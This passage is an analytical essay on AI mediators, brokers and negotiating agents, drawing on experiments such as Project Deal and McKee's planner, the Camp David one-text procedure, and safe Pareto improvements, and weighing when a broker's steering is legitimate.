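Most players didn't know there were bots in the game. When Shirado and Christakis told some groups which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, the link-cutting bots still raised cooperation. This makes sense, since a player who wants to get away from a defector has the same reason to do so after learning that a bot made the offer.

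The joint gain depends on the number of links as well as the cooperation rate. Cooperating with a neighbour costs a player 5 cents and gives the neighbour 10, for a net gain of 5 cents. If 80 per cent of players cooperate and everyone has four neighbours, the net gain averages 16 cents per player each round, compared with 17.5 cents if 70 per cent cooperate and everyone has five neighbours. The link-cutting bots reduced the number of links at first, but by the last round there were about as many as in groups without bots. With these bots, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, which didn't happen with the other kinds of bot.

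*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs and group size, but 15 rounds. Its planner was a neural network that had learned by trial and error with simulated players. It saw every link and everyone's latest choice, and recommended links to add or cut. Players could accept or reject each recommendation.

Cooperation ended at 77.7 per cent in the planner's groups, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose links never changed. That gap overstates what the planner's strategy contributed, because cooperation reached 57.0 per cent with random recommendations and 61.2 per cent with a simple rule for separating defectors from cooperators.

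The planner's recommendations were surprisingly lenient towards defectors. It recommended cutting nearly every link between two defectors, but in the early rounds it often recommended linking defectors to cooperators. Defectors therefore ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. Shirado and Christakis had tested a similar-sounding approach, with bots that offered only new links to cooperators, and cooperation fell from 69.9 to 31.7 per cent. Those bots never offered to cut a link, whereas the planner's recommendations became stricter as the game went on. In another experiment by Shirado and Christakis, a single bot that offered to add or cut links, depending on how people were behaving, raised cooperation.

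Groups with the planner had high total earnings and little inequality, but defectors still earned more on average than cooperators. A reliable cooperator could fairly complain that the planner kept introducing him to people who took advantage of him. He could refuse any introduction, but he had to judge each one separately, while the planner arranged the whole network.

McKee and colleagues treat each acceptance as evidence of what players wanted. They suggest that future systems might also let people opt out of the planner, and that a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group. Such an explanation seems feasible, because they wrote a simpler version of the planner that worked about as well. This version recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last.

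Adding more bots may not always increase cooperation. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) developed a mathematical model in which cooperation peaks when bots make up an intermediate share of the network, because too many bots keep cooperators from forming clusters. They tested the model on simulated players, not people.

### A mediator that knows both sides' priorities

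The AI mediator in the jersey dispute acted more like a broker, because it could suggest terms. It also had data on how each side had divided 100 points among the refund, the two bad reviews and the apologies. Hale and Gratch had 164 people play the seller against an AI buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator recruited online, and some had no mediator.

| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
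|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| How often the mediator suggested a trade-off when it had the chance | 38% | 7% | |

The differences in failed talks could easily have arisen by chance, but the difference in trade-offs is much clearer. One human mediator, for example, told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. The AI asked whether they would accept a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or else a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. Its instructions were to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but by drafting two packages it also gave them a small set of options to choose from.

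Hale and Gratch expected the AI to help most where there was most to trade. They measured the potential for trade by how differently the two sides had spread their points across the issues (one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists). This measure is 0 if both sides weight the issues in the same proportions, and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. The more potential there was, the better the AI did compared with the human mediators. This pattern was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). For the joint gain, it narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056).

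This analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that the AI did better than leaving the parties alone. It also counted a walkout as zero points for both sides, so a higher score could come from more agreements, better agreements or both.

A settlement with a higher total can also leave one side with fewer points. Suppose a seller with average priorities gives the refund and the buyer removes its bad review. On these two issues, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller about 30, a total of 87. If there is no refund and the review stays up, the buyer gets 14 and the seller 39, a total of 53. Both settlements are better than a walkout, but the seller prefers the one with the smaller total. A mediator that aimed for the largest total would steer this seller toward the refund. In the experiment, the AI's success doesn't seem to have hurt sellers, since only their points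 rose significantly with potential.

The AI also seemed to calm the sellers down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages averaged 0.24 just before the AI stepped in and 0.18 just after. It did not drop significantly after human mediators' messages. However, another language model scored the emotion, and its scores matched human raters' only moderately for anger and hardly at all for sadness. The human mediators were also novices, and trained ones might have done better. Hale and Gratch say that anyone planning to use such an AI in high-stakes disputes would need to compare it with professionals.

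After the dispute, participants stated their preferences again. The correlation between their first and second answers averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean that people kept the same order of priorities. The scoring used the first answers, so a deal that scored well might have scored worse by the second. The mediator may have changed what participants wanted, as the AI may have done in the pre-mediation study. They may also have changed their minds on their own, or not cared much about priorities they had invented for a made-up dispute.

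Participants learned only at the end which of the others had been AI. A mediator openly labelled as AI might be less successful, since players in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game offered less to opponents with that label. However, those opponents were competing with the players for the same points, which a mediator doesn't do.

### Help that people like and help that pays

People can also use an AI that works only for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept.

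Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had planned. A delegate made the move for the player, who could read its reasons but not stop it. Players could decline the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

The table compares each kind of help with groups that had no AI. Those groups achieved 0.537 of the largest total gain possible in their games.

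| Kind of help | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The other 21 per cent wanted no AI. The most popular kind of help benefited the group least, while the delegate benefited it most but had fewer than half as many supporters.

How much people gave up by preferring the adviser is less certain. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate's effect on the group as significant, but it was significant only before they corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.033 before, p = 0.10 after). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI. For individual players, access to the delegate was associated with a gain of 0.028, about 16 per cent of what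 players earned without AI, and this wasn't significant either.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's poor results to a "human filter", in which people ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious. Players did some of this. Only 30.5 per cent of those who consulted the coach about an offer changed it, and adviser users who edited an offer made it smaller more often than larger. But players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6 per cent of the time.

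The offers that other players accepted don't fit the explanation well. Trades that players proposed with the adviser's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, nearly as much as the 3.29 from trades the delegate proposed. The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved the whole market, but they admit that the adviser games had about as many good AI offers and didn't show the same benefit.

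Time pressure may also have contributed. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. That left users of the adviser and coach less time to think, while the delegate acted on its own.

The AI delegates don't seem to have exploited people who bargained for themselves. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers each earned an average of 0.218 of the possible total, compared with 0.201 for players who delegated and 0.179 for players in the groups without AI. But players chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may have been better bargainers. The difference between 0.218 and 0.179 wasn't significant after correction, and some players could have been worse off because of the delegates even if the average rose.

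It would be hasty to give people the delegate regardless of what they prefer just to raise the total. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI outperformed human players. Many who chose the adviser valued keeping control, and risking a few points to have the final say isn't obviously a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. They warn that users who feel they have to check every move will lose much of the benefit. It seems just as likely that users will stop checking and so give up control without quite deciding to.

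### Strong and weak agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which some people had a weaker model than others, whereas everyone in the chip game had the same one. For a week in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then made deals without checking back with anyone. Each agent worked for one person, so none was a neutral broker.

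The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals counted. One person ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, without carrying out their deals. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Opus users made about two more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these differences are sizeable. In the most extreme case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and for $38 when represented by Haiku.

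The $27 that the seller lost by having Haiku went to the buyer, so the bike's price changed how the two people divided the joint gain but not its size. The seller may still have preferred $38 to keeping a broken bike, just as South preferred 3.5 points to 3. The Opus agents' extra deals may have added to the joint gain, or they may have been trades that other people's agents would otherwise have made.

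People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Before finding out which model had made which deals, participants ranked what they had bought and sold in each version. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

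Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to favour Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. An average fairness rating near 4 could also come from opposite complaints that cancel out. People ranked whole bundles of goods, so some may have cared more about getting a book they wanted than losing a few dollars. They were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

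Telling a weak agent to bargain hard doesn't seem to make up for its weakness. Some participants gave such instructions, and the items they sold went for about $6 more. But they had also asked for about $26 more in the first place, and once Anthropic allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant. Buyers who wanted their agents to be aggressive didn't pay less.

Instructions also mattered less than the model in Project Swap, a book exchange that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents bargained over who got which book. Realtid reports 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus made about six times as much difference.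 Anthropic also re-ran each exchange dozens of times with different models and instructions.

So asking an agent to be considerate left its user only slightly worse off. It may even help the user in other settings. In a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, reported by Realtid, AI agents carried out more than 180,000 negotiations over things like jobs and leases, and warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Vaccaro thinks that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But if mainly rich people get the strongest agents, she says, the gap in bargaining power could grow.

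A neutral broker wouldn't necessarily close that gap. Suppose North sends a strong agent to the talks and South sends a weak one. If the broker only carries offers between them, North's agent keeps its advantage. If the broker proposes deals itself, South depends less on its agent's bargaining skill, but the broker needs to know what South wants.

Anthropic found that the agents in the book exchange traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes. A longer chat might fix this for books, since readers lose little by revealing what they like. South has more to lose by answering a broker's questions, because its answers may also reveal how little it would accept.

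## One deal, six ways of steering toward it

Suppose both cooperatives answer the broker's questions anyway. The broker now knows each side's reserve price, the least that side would accept. It has found the same four deals as before: A (6 points for North and 6 for South), B (7 and 4), C (4 and 7) and D (9 and 3.5). Without a deal, each side gets 3. The table lists six ways the broker might proceed. In each, both sides sign the deal the broker recommends, which is A unless the table says otherwise.

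| What the broker does | Consent test | Outcome test | Publicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shows all four deals and its reasons for favouring A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Shows only A, but states the rule that picked it | Passes if both sides accepted the rule beforehand | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Shows only D and hides A | Fails, unless a bare signature is enough | Passes | Fails |
| 4. Recommends A with true but one-sided facts about collapsing fish stocks | Doubtful | Passes | Fails |
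| 5. Invents a deadline to get A signed | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 6. Keeps each side's reserve price secret, as both agreed | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the broker can announce the practice |

Every deal here gives both sides more than 3 points, so all six methods pass the outcome test. A stricter test that failed a deal whenever another available deal was better for both sides wouldn't help much. D would still pass, because North would lose 3 points by switching to A. To fail D, we would have to compare South's 3.5 points with the 6 it could have had, and explain why South was entitled to that comparison. The invented deadline and the full list of deals also both lead to 6 points each, so we couldn't tell those two methods apart by their points.

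### Why the verdicts differ

The broker that shows all four deals still steers, because it argues for A and people often follow an adviser when the options are close. But North knows what it would give up under A. It can also read the broker's argument and reply that its own boats fish more cheaply, so a deal that gives it more quota would produce more in total, though this may not persuade anyone.

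Suppose the broker shows only A and states its rule, which is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. North has more to complain about than South, because it would have got 9 under a rule that picked the largest total. If both sides accepted the product rule before the search began, North knowingly risked getting less. If the broker first stated the rule in the offer, North has agreed to A but not to the rule, though it knows there were other deals to ask about.

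People disagree about whether the broker wrongs South by hiding A when South still gains. The answer depends on what the broker agreed to do. This broker offered to find deals for both sides, and South relied on that offer, so the broker owes South more than a gain of half a point. A defender of the broker can say that South had no right to A, which also needed North's signature, and that someone who sells you a used car doesn't have to mention a cheaper one down the road. That comparison would be fair if the broker worked for North, because South would then expect it to keep quiet about A and would send someone to bargain on its own behalf.

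In the fish stocks case, the broker says only true things and recommends an equal split. Suppose it shows both sides a survey in which the number of adult fish has collapsed, but leaves out another that found plenty of young ones. The omission hardly affects the choice between A and no deal, since A is better either way, but it matters more to the choice among the deals. If North thinks a season without a deal would be worth 1 point instead of 3, it has less reason to hold out for D. North might still have accepted A after seeing both surveys, so the verdict on consent is doubtful. But the broker couldn't comfortably tell North that it had left out the good news to stop North from asking for more. It could easily have shown both surveys and said which one it trusted.

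A good result would most plausibly excuse the invented deadline if the delegates already think A is the best deal they can get but keep putting off signing it. The broker then gets them to act on their own judgment, which seems a little like Mill's law on working hours. But Mill's workers would know about the law and could therefore want it, while the delegates sign because they believe something false. If they want someone to hurry them, the broker can ask for permission in advance.

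A broker can also create pressure honestly. If it really will stop work on Friday, it can say so. President Jimmy Carter, who mediated between Israel and Egypt at Camp David in 1978, recalled in the Carter Center's *Camp David 25th Anniversary Forum* (2004) that he asked an aide on the eleventh day to prepare a speech announcing failure, and that the breakthrough came on the twelfth. Aharon Barak, one of Israel's negotiators, advised at the same forum against exploiting the other side's mistakes, because they will eventually come to light and do only damage. An invented deadline will too, especially if the broker hopes to work in the bay next year. But the lie would be wrong even if nobody ever found out, because the delegates didn't agree to let the broker decide what they should believe.

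Keeping the reserve prices secret passes the publicity test only if agreed secrecy counts as disclosure. It should, since both sides know that the broker has a figure from the other and why it won't reveal it. But a broker that keeps the figures secret can still use them against the side that disclosed them. If South would settle for 3.5, for example, the broker could keep that figure from North but use it to build D, which gives South exactly 3.5. The agreement should therefore also cover how the broker may use the figures. It could allow the broker to use them only to rule out deals that one side would refuse.

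A mediator can also give a secret away by hinting at it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, Carter told the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, not to dwell on the opening proposal of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and suggested that Sadat had already agreed to several compromises. This may have reassured Begin, but Begin also learned from it that Sadat would settle for less than he was asking. The broker would harm South in the same way by telling North that South was "being flexible".

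### Four safeguards

A published selection rule lets North and South argue about the broker's method before they know which deal it will pick. But it also gives them a reason to supply misleading figures. Under the product rule, South could claim that it would get 5.6 points without a deal. Only A and C would then seem worth signing. A would appear to give North a gain of 3 and South a gain of 0.4, for a product of 1.2. C would appear to give them gains of 1 and 1.4, for a product of 1.4. The broker would pick C, and South would get 7 points instead of 6. A published rule also doesn't cover deals that the broker avoided finding.

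South could have avoided D if it had a right to request other menus. It could ask for every deal worth at least 5 points to it, and an honest broker would have to produce A and C. This works only if South thinks to ask, so the broker should state the right on every offer. The broker could also present several deals from the start. The *post settlement settlement* page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes a similar technique, in which negotiators make several offers at once without signalling a preference. Yet a list of several deals can be just as slanted as a single offer. If the broker showed only B and D, South would have to choose between 4 points and 3.5.

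Each side's veto protects it from the broker, but not from the other side's stubbornness. South can refuse anything it knows is worth less than 3. But if North learns about D, it can veto A and hold out for more, even though A would double North's points.

Competition between brokers helps most with hidden deals. If one broker offers only D, another can win South's business by revealing A. But both cooperatives have to sign, so they also have to agree on whose deal to take. North would rather hire a broker that seeks the largest total, and South one that seeks the largest product, so they may argue about brokers instead of quotas. Brokers that run the same AI model with similar instructions may also overlook the same deals.

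### One draft and many critics

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, created a method of mediation in which one person controls the whole text and relies on the parties' criticism to keep it acceptable. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text* traces the method from Fisher's writings to Carter's use of it at Camp David.

*Overview of the One-Text Procedure* describes a process in which one drafter or team does all the writing. The drafter shows the parties a draft, asks how and why it is unacceptable to them, then revises it and asks again. People criticise willingly, and their complaints reveal what they care about. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) adds that the parties can't edit the draft themselves. They can criticise it without offending each other, because neither of them wrote it. Nobody has to accept anything until the drafter thinks the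 text can't be improved, and then each side says yes or no.

This suited Begin and Sadat, who, Carter told the forum, spent the first three days shouting, banging on tables and stalking out, and didn't meet at all for the next ten. Carter did the drafting and argued over it with Barak and with Osama el-Baz, Sadat's adviser. Barak and el-Baz took whatever they had accepted back to their delegations for approval. An American participant in the failed 2000 summit between Israelis and Palestinians, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), thought Carter had managed his summit better. Carter had kept control of a text through more than twenty drafts, while the later summit, the participant wrote, "ran us".

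The method gave both sides many chances to object while the text could still change. Carter recalled in Time that Barak and el-Baz immediately accepted many suggestions he had expected them to oppose, and that their superiors rarely questioned these again. But Barak refused to discuss Israeli settlements at all, which limited what the drafter could achieve. When the two sides couldn't agree on details, they deliberately used vaguer wording that both could accept. A fishing quota leaves less room for vague wording, because it has to specify how many fish each boat may land.

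The drafter still had a lot of power. Recalling what it was like to argue with Carter over a draft, Barak asked, "how much can you argue with the president of the United States?" People outside the talks had even less influence. The summit also dealt with self-rule for the West Bank and Gaza, though no Palestinian delegation attended. The American diplomat Harold Saunders, in *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, invited other parties to the conflict to adhere to the framework. They could accept or decline a text that others had negotiated.

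In the bay, the broker could begin with D as a draft. South would object that its share was too small, and North might object to the inspections. The broker could then move toward A without either side having to propose it. This is better for South than getting D as a final offer, because South can object before it has to decide. But how hard it objects will depend on what it thinks is possible, and the broker decides when to stop revising. If South settles for B, it may never learn that another draft would have given it 2 more points. Fisher's method therefore works best when the parties also have the right to see other deals.

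### Improving a deal after signing it

Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School suggested that negotiators keep looking for a better deal after reaching one. He called the result a post-settlement settlement. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it. The original deal stands unless they all prefer a new one.

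The deal that pays the broker's own firm for an expensive inspection scheme leaves North with 5 points and South with 3.5. Both might sign it to avoid overfishing. Once they have signed, they can use a different broker to look for something better without fear of ending up with nothing. A gives them 6 each, so both would gain by switching. But B and D are also at least as good for both sides as the deal they signed, so they still have to choose among the three.

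If South has already signed D, this procedure won't move the two sides to A, because North is now guaranteed 9 points and would lose 3 of them. South therefore needs to learn about A before it signs, however many rounds of improvement follow. A side that expects a later search may also bargain harder at first, since whatever it wins becomes the least it can end up with.

### Replacing bad outcomes in advance

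Parties can also agree on improvements before they bargain, without knowing how the bargaining will turn out. A safe Pareto improvement replaces each outcome that might have happened with one that is at least as good for everybody. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea for people who send representatives, either humans or AI agents, to negotiate for them.

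In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative, who either demands the desert or gives way. If both demand it, the countries go to war. The countries can prevent this war by giving their representatives two instructions. The representatives must not use soldiers, so if both demand the desert, nobody gets hurt. They must also treat that harmless clash as if it were as bad as war.

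| What the representatives do | Payoffs under ordinary instructions | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agreement depends on the order to treat the clash as war. A representative who knew that a clash was harmless would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would demand it and each country would get 1, so a country that would otherwise have won the desert, worth 2, would be worse off. With the order in place, each representative has the same reasons as before to demand or give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the representatives will behave as they would have without the agreement. The difference is that war no longer follows if both demand the desert. Each country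 makes its instructions conditional on the other's giving the same ones, since otherwise either country could win by secretly sending an army.

Trying to agree on a fixed result, such as tossing a coin for the desert, can fail. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each side expects the other to give way, each thinks it would lose by accepting the coin toss. Even a side that privately expects to give way has a reason to claim the opposite. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it is better than the original game whichever side turns out to be right.

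Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how to improve a conflict without asking anyone to pretend that a harmless result is terrible. In one example, each side can stand firm or swerve. If both stand firm, each gets −9. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. They replace every payoff *v* with

new payoff = 0.5*v* + 2.5.

Each side now loses 2 points in a crash instead of 9. A side that swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, if both swerve each gets 4 instead of 3, and a side that wins still gets 5. This change keeps the payoffs in the same order and halves every difference between them, so neither side has a new reason to stand firm. The sides reach these payoffs partly by committing to different actions and partly by paying each other. In simulations of randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common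 and more valuable.

A broker could use the same approach to make failed talks less harmful without deciding who gets more fish. Suppose AI agents negotiate for North and South. If they fail to agree, a modest catch limit takes effect that gives each side 4 points instead of 3, but the agents bargain as if failure were still worth 3. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, sees it as an advantage that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and that neither loses bargaining power. For South, this is also a limitation, because the approach doesn't improve a bad split. If South's agent would have accepted D before, it still will, and nobody can replace D with another of the four deals without making one side worse off.

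*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) comes closest to the broker's position, because it considers someone who decides which game two other people will play. That person can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better without predicting how either will end. The reasoning works for whatever "better" means to the person choosing, so a broker could also use it to find changes that are sure to raise its own fee. North and South would still have to check that the change was better for them.

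### Choosing among the replacements

The parties often have more than one safe replacement to choose from, and they may disagree about which to use. If talks fail, one catch limit might give North 5 points and South 4, while another gives North 4 and South 5. Both are better than 3 each, but North will prefer the first and South the second, and they may end up with neither if each insists on its favourite.

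Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem and suggest that a party can be accommodating. South could accept whichever replacement North demands, provided that nobody could safely improve it further. Even then, South would often gain, because the replacement removes the worst result. If the two sides' positions are symmetrical, they might also settle naturally on an equal replacement. This helps less in the bay, because North's boats are cheaper to run.

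*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for parties that act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. One time slot gives the first user 3 points and the second 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot, but both can carry an extra instruction to switch to the third slot if they would otherwise disagree and the other program would also switch.

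They argue that, under certain assumptions about what the parties expect of each other, each party will be willing to renegotiate at least as far as a particular fallback. This fallback gives each party the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning any outcome that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. If the four deals and no deal were the only possible results in the bay, North's lowest efficient payoff would be 4, from C, and South's would be 3.5, from D. North could then count on at least 4 and South on at least 3.5, instead of 3 each. South can safely offer North this fallback because it gives North no more than North would get by conceding to C, so North has no reason to make the talks fail.

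The parties could still reach something better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the method doesn't ensure it. Sometimes each side will refuse to go beyond the fallback because it expects the other to give way.

Even the smaller guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the results assume that the parties commit independently, without seeing each other's commitments first. Each must also expect that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. Otherwise North might demand more because failed talks had become less harmful, and South would have reason not to take part. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards, which might be easier for two fishing cooperatives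 to manage than reading each other's code. DiGiovanni says one of the algorithms from the 2024 work needs changing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which encourages the other side to exploit it. He thinks a conditional offer would probably fix this, but the formal argument still needs checking.
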